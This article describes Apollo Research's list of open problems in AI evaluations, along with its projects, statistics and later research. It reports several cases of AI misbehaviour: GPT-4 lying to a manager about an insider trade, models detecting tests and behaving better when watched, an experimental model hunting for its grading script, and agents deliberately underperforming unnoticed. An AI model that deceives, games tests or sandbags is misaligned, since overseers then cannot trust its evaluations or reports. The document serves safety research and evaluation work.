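# Apollo Research's "100+ concrete projects and open problems in evals": a project list for newcomers

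## What are evals, and why did Apollo Research publish a list of projects?

*A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals* is a shared online document with more than 100 suggestions for people who want to start testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and tendencies. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, posted it on 22 March 2025, and more than 20 people in the field contributed ideas. Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024) defines evals, short for evaluations, as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems". That covers any property, but people who talk about evals usually have safety in mind.

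Apollo Research launched in May 2023 and mainly studies scheming, where an AI model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. Hobbhahn, its co-founder and chief executive, previously did a doctorate in machine learning in Tübingen and worked part-time for Epoch, a group that forecasts AI progress. Apollo was a non-profit when the list came out, but it has since moved its work into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission (Apollo Research, 2026).

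### What evals measure, and who relies on them

A capability eval tests what a system can do when evaluators try to get its best performance. SWE-bench, a well-known example, consists of 2,294 software problems from real projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a model's score is the share it fixes.

A propensity eval, which Apollo's starter guide calls an "alignment eval", tests what a system tends to do when it could act otherwise. In 2023 Apollo Research put OpenAI's GPT-4 in the role of a stock trader at a simulated firm and gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip, lied to its manager about the reason, and stuck to the lie when questioned directly. The test measured whether GPT-4 would report the trade honestly, which it was clearly able to do.

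Capability and propensity results can differ, since a model might be capable of designing a pandemic virus and never do it. *Ideas for the Evals Hackathon*, which Hobbhahn, Scheurer and Balesni wrote while at Apollo, explains why capability results are also easier to trust. Suppose a model hides how much biology it knows. Evaluators can fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on biology tasks, which should make it reveal what it knows. If it still fails, they can be fairly confident that it lacks the ability. They can't do this in a propensity eval, because its purpose is to observe what the model does unforced. A model that behaves well in a propensity eval may be doing so only because it has recognised the test.

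Bad behaviour in a staged test also needs careful interpretation. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, warns that such findings are easy to misread because researchers deliberately set up conflicts and temptations to see what might happen. Apollo Research's starter guide makes a related distinction between red-teaming and benchmarking. In red-teaming, evaluators try many inputs to find out whether they can produce a behaviour at all. Benchmarking estimates how often the behaviour occurs across a fixed set of cases. The insider-trading test is closer to red-teaming, because it showed that GPT-4 could deceive its user without being told to, but not how often this would happen in a real trading firm.

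Companies and governments nevertheless base large decisions on evals. The main examples in Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) are the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which tie safeguards and releases to the capabilities that evals find. OpenAI, for instance, rated its o1-preview model "medium" for help with weapons of mass destruction and for persuasion. Its policy allowed the release only of models rated medium or below, so a higher rating would have blocked the release. The EU's AI Act also relies on evals to decide which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", although in late 2024 lawmakers had not yet specified which capabilities would count.

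The role of outside evaluators has grown since then. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) recounts that they often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. In September 2026 the leading AI companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes this step but raises some concerns about how the companies will carry it out. Two months later, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months.

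### The case for newcomers

All this work needs people, and Apollo Research had argued since the starter guide of January 2024 that beginners could do some of it. Its reasons were that the field was so young that many basic techniques and questions were still open, and that evals required less background knowledge than many other fields, so a newcomer could make a useful contribution very early on. In Apollo's view, evaluators alternate between conceptual work (deciding what to measure and what would count as strong evidence) and execution (writing the code, running the models and going through the results). It also held that many questions in a young field are conceptually simple, and that progress comes from people who get fairly simple tasks done quickly.

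The guide advised beginners to measure something and iterate. They would choose a property that seemed interesting, play with a model until they found a crude way to measure it, make the procedure rigorous, look for its weaknesses, and refine it. They could instead spend the time on general skills such as prompting and fine-tuning, but Hobbhahn strongly recommended the hands-on project as the fastest way to learn. He thought a mentor was helpful but not necessary.

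The evidence for this was Apollo's own experience. The guide has no figures on how newcomers fared, and *The Evals Gap*, which Apollo Research published ten months later, makes evals sound much harder. It estimates that one suite of high-quality evals can occupy a small research team full-time for several months. It cites SWE-bench, which was already in wide use when people discovered that a significant number of its problems were underspecified or impossible to solve. Fixing it required many skilled software engineers to check the problems by hand. Both accounts can be right, because a beginner can answer a small question about a model in a week, while an eval reliable enough to base a release decision on takes far more work. It is therefore unclear how much beginners' projects ease the shortage of good evals, except by turning some beginners into professionals.

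The advice also had a gap, because newcomers to a field are badly placed to know which property is worth measuring. Hobbhahn, Scheurer and Balesni had made a first attempt to fill it with a few pages of ideas for an evals hackathon, which the organisation Apart Research held on 24 November 2023. Apollo also shared the starter guide with participants. The ideas document was rough, with one numbered list ending in "TODO", and most of its suggestions were small enough for a weekend. Some were very loose, such as picking a favourite cognitive bias and checking whether a model has it. Others were close to a finished experimental plan. Scheurer proposed taking a published lie detector, which asks a model unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie, and trying it on GPT-4's lies about the insider tip. If it worked there, one could try to break it, for example by giving the model a different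 persona first.

Two more pieces followed in the autumn of 2024. Apollo Research's *An Opinionated Evals Reading List*, from October, opens with five favourite papers and then sorts many more by subject, marking each as "core" or "other". The compilers added blunt comments. For example, they advise individuals not to spend much time building their own LM agents, which are language models with tools and a loop that lets them carry out multi-step tasks. They recommend using the best public agent instead, since the big companies probably have better agents anyway.

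Then, on 13 November, Apollo Research published *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. Inspect is an open-source framework for building and running evals, made by the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Apollo had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework, but switched to Inspect after a three-month trial. The migration took weeks and left Apollo with less control over the framework's design. The main benefit was that evals became easier to share. Apollo's staff had found it painful to translate their evals into whatever software a partner used, and many independent researchers already used Inspect by default. Newcomers could now work with the same free tool as Apollo's staff.

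### The plan of November 2024

On 11 November 2024, Hobbhahn published *The Evals Gap* on the forum where he posted most of his work. He called for funding to cover building evals as well as running them, since running them may be only about a tenth of the effort and cost. He also called for the money to be spread widely, including to individual researchers. On 16 November, he published *Which evals resources would be good?*, in which he said he wanted to make a serious effort to expand the evals field and asked readers what would help.

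His own first suggestion was a long list of open problems. It should mix well-scoped projects that a newcomer could start right away with more complex, less well-defined ones for, say, doctoral students. He had already started the list, and several people had promised to contribute.

Most of his other proposals were ways to get working knowledge out of evaluators' heads:

- more examples for Inspect, with the designer's reasoning explained and with complicated setups such as several agents at once
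- a playbook for building evals, which he had begun and then left, because almost all the benefit lay in details he had no time to write
- videos of everyday work, for instance someone building a semi-realistic eval for one or two hours
- recorded walks through the most important papers, which he thought he might make himself
- a Slack workspace, if enough people wanted one
- workshops at the big machine-learning conferences, which he hoped somebody else would organise

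He also wanted demonstrations that would show policymakers and the general public what LM agents can do, so that ordinary people would be less shocked by the agents that were about to arrive. These demonstrations did not have to be frightening.

Hobbhahn wanted getting into evals to be "easy" and "attractive". Easy meant that it should be like logging into Netflix, with enjoyable material at the right level one click away. Attractive meant something like arousing curiosity. He recalled reading interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's analysis of "grokking", in which a neural network that has memorised its training data suddenly learns the general rule. Hobbhahn spent the next few days replicating the results because he was hooked, not because he had reasoned that it was the best use of his time. He thought evals had moments like that too, such as when an agent solves a hard task in a way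 nobody had foreseen, but that the field had done a poor job of conveying them.

He wrote that the plan was largely to copy what Nanda had done for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs internally. Nanda's materials included a list of 200 open problems.

The budget was small. In his post, Hobbhahn put the typical grant at $5,000 to $15,000, enough to pay someone to build resources full-time for a few months. He put the total for the first year at $50,000 to $100,000, which would cover between three and twenty grants. He offered to pass the money on without taking a cut, but he did not yet have it and made no promises to applicants.

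Only four comments came in, so they are weak evidence of what the field wants, but two were detailed. The founder of a start-up that designs safety evals asked for a better open-source agent. The company had no capacity for good elicitation (the work of getting a model's best performance on a capability eval), and the founder believed that its evals lost a lot of signal because the basic agent in Inspect was too weak to explore properly. A reader with little knowledge of evals asked for a short overview of the field, a set of starter projects and a set of more advanced ones that met real research needs. This reader also strongly valued tools that work well without much adjustment, and suspected that Nanda's software library and its worked tutorials had done a huge amount to popularise interpretability. If so, a list of problems would reproduce only part of what Hobbhahn was trying to copy.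 A researcher at the University of Tübingen offered to join any group that formed, and the fourth commenter suggested turning the whole thing into a game.

### How the list was made

Hobbhahn and his collaborators spent four months collecting contributions from people at Apollo and at METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that work on testing and controlling AI systems. Other contributors worked at the policy institute RAND, governments' AI safety institutes, the leading AI companies, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts. Many academics and some independent researchers also contributed. Contributors did not necessarily speak for their employers.

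The finished document opens with two goals. The first is to offer "ready to go" ideas that a newcomer could carry out in a few days or weeks. The second is to offer research projects that could easily lead to one or more academic papers, for example as the start of a PhD. Hobbhahn had described the same mix in November, and it is close to what the inexperienced commenter had asked for. The editors wanted both capability and propensity evals.

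Readers can start on a project without asking permission. They can also write to the people named beside the ideas, though the document warns that those people might not have time to answer, or leave a comment asking others to get in touch. Contributors can sign their ideas or stay anonymous. The editors particularly encourage researchers to describe a finished project and add the follow-up questions they didn't get to, because these "typically make for great projects". Hobbhahn kept the option of turning off comments if the contributions were poor or got out of hand, but comments were still on in a November 2025 copy of the document.

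## How is the list organised, and what does a project look like?

*A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals* has four parts of very unequal length. The first, on building more and better evals, opens with general advice, such as improving a published eval or moving one into Inspect. It then groups ideas by area: scheming, autonomy, AI research and development, control, biology, cybersecurity, persuasion, groups of agents, propensity evals and miscellaneous. The second part covers the science of evals, meaning any work that makes evaluation more rigorous and its results easier to replicate and predict. Its topics are predicting scores, elicitation, coverage (how much of the real-world problem a set of evals represents), statistics and quality assurance.

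The third part, on conceptual work, is about which evals to build and why. The fourth covers software, mainly additions to Inspect such as dashboards and tools that search transcripts for the reasons an agent failed. An appendix contains a six-act story by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about a "village" of AI agents that work on a public live stream. Kokotajlo calls it a "success fantasy" that is also a pitch.

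The heading "Evaluation gaming" appears twice with different meanings. Under scheming, it covers models that recognise a test or deliberately do badly on it. Under quality assurance, it covers models that score too well because they were trained on test material, either by accident or because a developer wanted a better score.

### Difficulty, time and credit

Most entries start with a difficulty rating, a time estimate and the name of whoever suggested the idea. Some also offer help: Jérémy Scheurer of Apollo would love to supervise a project on predicting when LM agents will gain new abilities, and the researcher Sunishchal Dev offers mentoring and help with funding for a public leaderboard of safety benchmarks. Hobbhahn's name is on 21 of the 48 rated entries, so the list reflects his view more than the number of contributors might suggest.

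Those 48 are also well short of the "100+ suggestions" that Hobbhahn announced in the forum post *100+ concrete projects and open problems in evals*. In the November 2025 copy, ten further headings have suggestions but no ratings, and the total passes 100 only if one counts the bullet points inside entries. Counting them is fair for some entries, such as one on AI research tasks with quick feedback, which contains ten separate ideas, from writing fast code for graphics chips to replicating a published paper. Other bullet points are little more than a link to a paper and the words "replicate and extend".

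The table sorts the rated entries by difficulty, counting "simple" as "easy". The middle columns use the shortest time in each estimate, and the last column counts entries whose longest time is also a month or less.

| Difficulty | Entries | Shortest time in days | Shortest time in weeks | Shortest time a month or more | Longest time within a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
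| Easy to medium | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium | 14 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Medium to hard | 11 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 48 | 2 | 17 | 29 | 12 |

By the editors' estimates, only about a quarter of the list meets their first goal of projects that take a newcomer days or weeks. Nineteen entries have estimates that start below a month, but some of these cover only a rough first version. For instance, turning a company's safety policy into a working eval is rated "hard" and takes a week for a first version but "multiple months" for the whole project. Only seven entries are both easier than medium and sure to fit within a month. The longest projects, two at 3–18 months and one at 6–18 months, suit the second goal of research papers and doctorates.

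A low difficulty rating doesn't always mean a small project. Dev's leaderboard is rated "simple-medium", but would take two to three months and cost a low five-figure sum to develop, plus perhaps $100 for each model on each benchmark. Most estimates also don't specify whether the work is for one person or a team, or whether it is full-time or spare-time.

### Improving an eval that already exists

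The project "Improve existing evals" takes between two days and a month, depending on the person's ambition. Hobbhahn suggests choosing a public eval, reading its samples in detail and noting everything wrong with them, such as syntax errors, wrong labels and questions that don't measure the intended concept. The newcomer then writes down what a good sample looks like and turns this into a rubric from 1 to 10, with at least one real sample for every score. A language model grades the whole set using the rubric. The newcomer checks the grades of some of the best, worst and randomly chosen samples, and revises the rubric until the grades seem right. A model can then write new samples to the same specification. Anyone who thinks the result is better than the original can publish it and tell the original authors.

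The entry links to a worked example, *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (2024), which Dev and colleagues wrote while training under Hobbhahn. It examines 24,500 multiple-choice questions from an Anthropic dataset introduced in Perez and colleagues' *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). The questions test whether a model's answers express tendencies such as seeking power or wealth. People wrote about a third of the questions, and language models wrote the rest.

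Dev and colleagues had GPT-4o mini grade the questions, using a rubric and 12 graded examples. They chose a grader from a different family than the model that wrote the questions, because models tend to favour their own work. The human-written questions averaged 7.2 and the model-written ones 8.1. A much bigger problem, which the grades did not reveal, was that the two sets of power-seeking questions produced very different results even though they were supposed to measure the same thing. Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

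The team's own new questions also averaged 8.1, and 8.5 after the team removed those graded below 7. The increase isn't evidence of better questions, since removing the lowest grades always raises the average. As a more independent check, the team asked a model for the most and the least power-seeking answer it could give. When the model failed, the question was often confusing or mislabelled, or so unethical that the model refused to answer.

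Someone with two days to spare can expect to find some of the errors in an eval, but not all of them. Benchmarks for agents can take months to improve, and Hobbhahn's example is again the repair of SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 were kept as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later audited 138 of these that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Every leading model it tested could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from its training. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

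### Comparing what a model says with what it does

The shortest project on the list, at 2–10 days, is Apollo's "Predictability between stated and revealed preferences". It uses the same Anthropic questions. One is whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without people double-checking it, and the power-seeking answer is that it would like to start today. The project tests how well such answers (stated preferences) predict what the model does (revealed preferences), such as whether it would actually skip a human review if it had the chance.

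The newcomer begins by turning one question into a small agent scenario by hand. For the question about code, the agent might get a bug to fix, a command that sends the fix to a human reviewer, and permission to install the fix without review. The agent must be able to respond freely, so a second model reads what it did and classifies the behaviour as power-seeking or not. The newcomer then makes a few more scenarios, checks them by hand, and uses them all as examples for a language model that converts the rest of the dataset.

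Researchers can check across the whole dataset whether a model that picks many power-seeking answers also often seeks power in the scenarios. They can also take a single pair, run the question and its scenario 100 times each, and compare the rates. A close match between answers and behaviour would be useful because multiple-choice questions are much cheaper to run than agents.

A poor match would be harder to interpret. The model may describe its own behaviour inaccurately, but the conversion may also have changed what the question was about, or the original question may have been poor. The last explanation is plausible because Claude 3 Haiku's answers changed so much depending on who wrote the questions. Apollo suggests Dev and colleagues' updated dataset as an alternative source.

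### Error bars and repeated tries

Projects like these produce percentages, and newcomers can easily read too much into a difference between two of them. "Apply more statistics to existing QA benchmarks", a simple project of 2–8 weeks, involves working out how large a difference must be to be statistically meaningful. The method comes from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), and Hobbhahn suggests starting with at least five of the question-and-answer evals available for Inspect.

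Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in an eval as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. A different draw would give a somewhat different score, and the standard error is an estimate of how much the score would vary between draws. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose a model scores 60% on 200 questions. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the usual 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 53% to 67%. If a second model scores 65%, the standard error of the difference is larger, about 4.8 points, because each score has its own error. The interval for the 5-point lead runs from about −4.5 to +14.5 points, so the lead may well be noise.

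When both models have answered the same questions, comparing their scores question by question gives a more precise estimate of the difference with little extra work. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so this comparison removes much of the variation that comes from the choice of questions. With 200 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, the standard error of the difference falls to about 3.4 points. That is still too large to distinguish a 5-point lead from chance, but about 360 questions would be enough. In one of Miller's examples, an eval needs 969 questions to detect a true 3-point difference four times out of five.

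Inspect already calculates the basic standard error, so most of the work in this project is on other tasks. One is to find groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage. These provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions, and on one reading test the correct standard error was three times the basic one.

The formula is also unreliable on small evals. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many evals with known true scores and found that with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. This hardly matters in the 200-question example, where the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, gives almost the same range, but it matters a great deal for rare dangerous behaviour. If a model misbehaves in none of 20 trials, the simple formula gives a standard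 error of zero, which implies certainty that the model never would, while the Wilson interval for the misbehaviour rate extends up to 16%.

The list has a separate entry on statistics for LM agents, rated medium-hard and estimated to take 2–6 months. Its description is a one-sentence instruction to extend Miller's paper to agents.

In "Reliability evals", three Princeton researchers point out that most evals measure what a system can do, and few measure what it does every time. They propose building tests for settings where reliability matters, such as customer service, modelled on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated shoppers and airline passengers. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k tries succeed, whereas the common measure pass@k is the chance that at least one does.

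An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on each independent attempt has a 99.97% chance of at least one success in five (1 − 0.2⁵), but only a 33% chance of five out of five (0.8⁵). The first number matters if somebody can check the attempts and keep the best, as with a computer program that has good tests. An airline that lets an agent change bookings needs the second number, because every attempt has to succeed.

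Both measures are averages over tasks. Another agent might always solve eight tasks out of ten and always fail the other two. It would also average 80%, but its pass@5 and pass^5 would both be 80%, and its owner could learn which requests to send to a human. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best agent in the 2024 tests, fell between the two. It solved 61% of the shopping tasks on a single try and just under 25% on all eight tries. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 2%, so it must have been able to solve some tasks dependably.

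Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times per task and found low consistency even in recent ones. They had to leave out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. An agent can't score well on pass^k if the answer key is wrong, so a reliability project may have to start with the kind of checking described in "Improve existing evals".

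### A hard project: how much effort is enough?

Evaluators often want to say that a model can't score above a certain level, because a safety claim depends on it. But better prompts, better tools or another week of work might have raised the score they measured. "Elicitation scaling laws", a project Hobbhahn rates as hard and estimates at 6–12 months, aims to address this problem. If scores rise smoothly with effort and then level off, evaluators could estimate the maximum score and how far below it they have stopped.

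Hobbhahn says this could be done by collecting figures from published papers or asking evaluators for their best guesses, but he expects such data to be hard to find. It could also be done with an experiment in which a statistically meaningful number of participants each try to raise a model's score on a benchmark as far as possible. They would work for at least ten hours, plausibly longer, while the researchers track what they do and how much it helps. He would start with the hardest level of the MATH competition problems and some of the SWE-bench tasks. Even twenty participants spending ten hours on each benchmark would need 400 hours of skilled work.

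The conceptual problems are at least as serious as the cost. Effort could mean the evaluators' hours, the money spent on the team or the amount of computation, and these needn't give the same curve. Hobbhahn also asks what to do about an evaluator who has learned many tricks on another eval, since it's unclear whether those hours should count. The curve may not be smooth, because one good idea can lift a score suddenly, and a plateau would then show only that these participants had run out of ideas. SWE-bench has also become a worse choice since he wrote the entry, because a model that remembers some of the solutions will distort any measurement of what effort adds.

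### Questions without a project

The hard entries describe something to do, but the conceptual part of the list has no rated entries. Its section on threat modelling (working out how AI could cause a particular harm and by what steps) gives some background reading and then questions about how to list all the threats, how to rank them if some may be many orders of magnitude more important than others, and whether rough probabilities would do better than experts' intuition. Hobbhahn thinks the existing literature is sparse and the usual approach unstructured, and he suggests borrowing methods from fields such as terrorism prevention. He doesn't say which methods, or what a finished piece of work would look like.

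One neighbouring section covers who should decide which eval results count as red lines, and what should happen when a model crosses one. Another covers validity, including construct validity, which is how well a test measures the concept it is meant to. Hobbhahn thinks the field can learn a lot about validity from other sciences, but warns against copying their methods wholesale, because researchers can easily rerun a test on a model, which won't remember its previous answers.

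The section on coverage, in the science part, is a little more developed. Hobbhahn admits that his definition is "hand-wavy" and asks whether a statement like "90% coverage" could have a precise meaning. He thinks a good project would be mostly theoretical, with a demonstration on a small benchmark. In one possible approach he sketches, an adversary would search for situations that the benchmark misses, perhaps defined as those whose results have a correlation below 0.75 with the results on its existing examples. Anyone who took this up would still have to choose which models to calculate the correlation over and justify the 0.75 threshold.

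## Has the list been used, and what became of its projects?

Researchers have done several of the listed projects, but there is no clear case of anyone doing one because of the list. Web searches found no write-up that credits the document, though they could easily miss an acknowledgement at the end of a paper, a hackathon entry or a student group's notes. The November 2025 copy of *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals* doesn't record any reader finishing a project either. It mentions work in progress, mostly in notes by people describing what they were already doing.

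The lack of public references to the list is fairly weak evidence that it went unused, because a newcomer's project may never be published. Hobbhahn recommends one of the hard projects, turning a company's safety policy into an eval, as potentially the fastest way to show competence to an employer. Someone who did that might send the result to Apollo or METR and never mention where the idea came from.

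### Who sent people to the list

The forum post *100+ concrete projects and open problems in evals* drew one comment. The commenter said it seemed like a great resource for people looking for somewhere to start, and encouraged anyone who needed money for a project to apply to a request for proposals. This was probably the request on capability evaluations from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. The request was due to close on 1 April 2025, ten days after the list came out.

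The list can't have prompted the call, which Open Philanthropy had announced by 5 February. Both documents ask, for instance, for more evals in Inspect and for better ways to predict the results of resource-intensive evals from those of evals that need fewer resources. But Hobbhahn had commented on drafts of the call, so the overlap isn't independent evidence that the field wanted these projects.

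The grants were also too large for most newcomers. Open Philanthropy expected to give between $200,000 and $5 million over six months to two years, far more than the small grants in Hobbhahn's plan of November 2024. A beginner who wanted to spend a few weeks adding error bars to existing benchmarks had little reason to apply. The call better suited teams that wanted to run a large experiment or build a very hard benchmark, ideally with tasks that take world-class experts days or more.

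Catherine Brewer, who drafted most of the call, published *Evals projects I'd like to see* a week before the deadline and recommended Hobbhahn's list at the end. One of Brewer's own suggestions, about password-locked models, follows the list almost word for word. Researchers train these models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Other researchers then try to recover the ability, and because they know what the model could do before, they can measure how much each method recovers. Brewer's post came out only days after the list, so the wording probably came from the list. This is the clearest trace of the list's influence, though it shows only that an idea moved from one set of suggestions to another.

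The list may have reached more beginners through teaching. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, has a guide for software engineers who want to make a first contribution in under a week. The guide suggests "Pick an open problem in evals", which very likely links to Hobbhahn's list. The guide is the first reading in *Unit 1* of a BlueDot project course, where participants choose what to work on.

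BlueDot's guide allows 20 to 40 hours, including at least a full day for the write-up. Few of the list's projects fit in that time, so a participant would usually have to do only part of one. The guide tells readers not to spend too much effort trying to be novel, and suggests reproducing one interesting finding with a small change. It describes a graduate who spent a few weekends fixing problems in an interpretability library, but gives no similar example for evals.

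The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, also links to Hobbhahn's post. It counts 13 papers on evals of autonomy, 13 on deception, 11 on situational awareness (which includes whether a model can tell a test from real use) and 5 on steganography, where a model hides information in ordinary-looking text. All four subjects are on the list, so the list's contributors clearly shared other researchers' interests. But most of these topics were prominent before March 2025, and people would have written many of the papers without the list.

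### Projects that already had an owner

Several of the more ambitious entries describe work that somebody had already started or was well placed to do. The clearest example is the village of AI agents, which Kokotajlo had spent months pitching to groups of engineers. One of them, Sage, a small organisation that builds AI demonstrations, went on to build it. The entry lists Sage as working on the project and gives a contact.

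The reliability entry had a similar history. Sayash Kapoor, one of the three Princeton researchers who suggested it, is also an author of the 2026 paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The idea led to research, but its proposers did not need the list to find it.

In other cases, the work came out before the list did. The UK's AI Security Institute suggested testing whether an agent can earn money on a freelance marketplace such as Fiverr. The entry links to SWE-Lancer, a February 2025 benchmark of real freelance software jobs, as a high-quality version of the idea. It also links to Vending-Bench, which tests whether an agent can run a simple business by having a model manage a simulated vending machine. A newcomer could still extend either benchmark, but the basic experiments have been done.

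The entry on human uplift trials is about measuring how much AI speeds up AI researchers. The proposed trial would randomly assign developers to work with AI assistance or with only Google, and compare how long they take. According to the entry, this would require many suitable participants and a lot of money to pay them. METR was already running a related trial when the list appeared. It randomised tasks instead of people, so each developer worked both with and without AI, which gives a more precise comparison when there are few participants. The 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. That result is for early-2025 tools and people who knew their code very well, so it is weak evidence about the effect of AI on research today.

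A list like this can go out of date quickly. Its entry on moving evals into Inspect lists six benchmarks, and for three of them someone had already attempted a port or was working on one. The editors warn that some may be in Inspect by the time anyone reads the entry, but add that a second implementation does little harm.

All this makes the list look more useful for finding collaborators than for finding untouched problems. One contributor, who signs as Teun, offers comments or invites people to get in touch in six places. His group was testing whether agents can deliberately do badly on machine-learning tasks without a monitor noticing, and it wanted more people. Hobbhahn gave coordination as one of the list's purposes when he announced it, so these notes are a sensible use of it. Only private messages would show whether anyone joined a project this way.

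### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

The later history of one question, evaluation awareness, matters for much of the rest of the list. Hobbhahn and the UK's AI Security Institute suggested several ways to find out whether a model can tell an eval from real use. Researchers could interview it after each kind of session, show it transcripts and ask which are real, or ask it to describe its surroundings and see whether it mentions a test. They could also tell it to answer in one language if it thinks it is in an eval and in another if it doesn't.

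Hobbhahn was already supervising a team on this through MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers. On 17 February, more than a month before the list came out, Pimpale, Giles and colleagues (2025) described their first four weeks of work in *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*. They collected 198 chats and agent transcripts, some from benchmarks and some meant to represent real use. Three of them rated how realistic each transcript looked, and the team used the average rating as the correct answer. They then asked several models whether each transcript was a test. Because the answers depended heavily on the wording, they tried 162 versions of the question and averaged the results.

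GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings matched the human ratings fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 for chats and 0.8 for agent transcripts, where 1 is perfect. In chats, multiple-choice options were the strongest sign of a test, while typing errors made a chat seem real. In agent transcripts, placeholder file names such as "foo/bar.py" suggested a test, while a user changing the requirements halfway through made the transcript seem more real.

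These results have serious limitations, most of which the team pointed out. The human raters often disagreed, so the "correct" answers were partly subjective. The team also struggled to find real agent transcripts and made some with Aider, an open-source coding assistant. Aider's formal instructions to the model seem to have revealed that these transcripts came from real use, which would make the models look better at recognizing real use than they were. Asking a model whether something is a test also suggests that it might be one. The study therefore shows that models could detect the clues when asked, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

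Fabien Roger reused the method and reported the results in a comment on *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*. He tried two of the questions on Anthropic's internal use of its coding agent, Claude Code. With the better question, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 94 of 100 sampled prompts to be real on all three tries, and the remaining six looked as if they might be tests. The other question produced far more false alarms. This is good evidence that a small project by newcomers can be useful to a leading AI company, but these newcomers had a mentor and had started before the list existed.

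Models were also beginning to say, unprompted, that they might be in a test. On 17 March 2025, five days before the list came out, Apollo Research reported that some models, especially versions of Claude, sometimes realised that its scenarios were tests of alignment. By November the problem had become much worse. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, recalled that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a possible test in perhaps 1–2% of cases. In an experimental model that Apollo studied with OpenAI, the rate rose from 2% early in a training run to 20.6% late in the same run. The later version also regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it.

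Noticing a test would be much less of a problem if it didn't change how a model behaves. To find out whether it does, Apollo and OpenAI edited the models' written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed remarks about being evaluated and less common when they inserted them. When Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Both experiments suggest that ordinary evals can make a model look safer than it is, though Hobbhahn said some questions about causality were still open.

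It isn't clear how to fix this. Apollo and OpenAI removed examples that mentioned evaluation from the data for one small training run, but awareness still went up. The plan in February had been to use the team's interview method to build scenarios that models believed were real, then write a guide for other evaluators. By November, Hobbhahn feared that any such method might only make awareness less visible. If evaluators keep changing a scenario until the model stops mentioning a test, the model may still suspect one without saying so.

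Making a scenario more realistic can backfire, because models have false beliefs about the world. Apollo built one eval in which a model from OpenAI's o4-mini series learned about its successor. The model rejected the idea of an o4 or o5 and insisted that the next model had to be GPT-5, so Apollo had to change the whole setup to fit what the model found plausible. Hobbhahn estimated on the list that building new scheming datasets would take one week to one month, which now looks optimistic if the datasets are meant to support conclusions about real behaviour.

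In September 2026 he testified to the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading. Around the same time, Apollo Research gave a further reason for embedding evaluators in AI companies. It said that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, including one involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

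Access was also the subject that excited Brewer most in March 2025, and the list has no section on it. Brewer wanted someone to work out what safety assurances outsiders can give at each level of access, and how much that access would weaken security. Apollo's October 2026 proposal addresses part of this question by setting out four claims that a developer would have to support to show that a model is safe from scheming, and the access that evaluators would need to check them.

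### What can still be done from outside?

Outside work is still worthwhile, but embedded evaluators change which entries are a good choice. The entries that have lost the most value are those that use a staged scenario to infer what a model would do in real life, such as the project on stated and revealed preferences. A newcomer can still build the scenarios in a few days, but if a model's answers and actions don't match, the reason may now be that it recognised only one of them as a test. It would help to use a model whose reasoning is public, count how often it mentions being tested, and report the results with and without those cases. This would still miss cases where the model suspects a test but doesn't write that down. Apollo could study OpenAI's o3 this way only because it had access to the model's reasoning.

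Some entries depend much less on what the model believes. Anyone can check a public benchmark for wrong answers or calculate better error bars from published results. Password-locked models are also a good choice, since researchers can make them from open-weight models and know in advance which ability is hidden. The main uncertainty is whether an ability a model is trained to hide is as easy to recover as one it hides for its own reasons.

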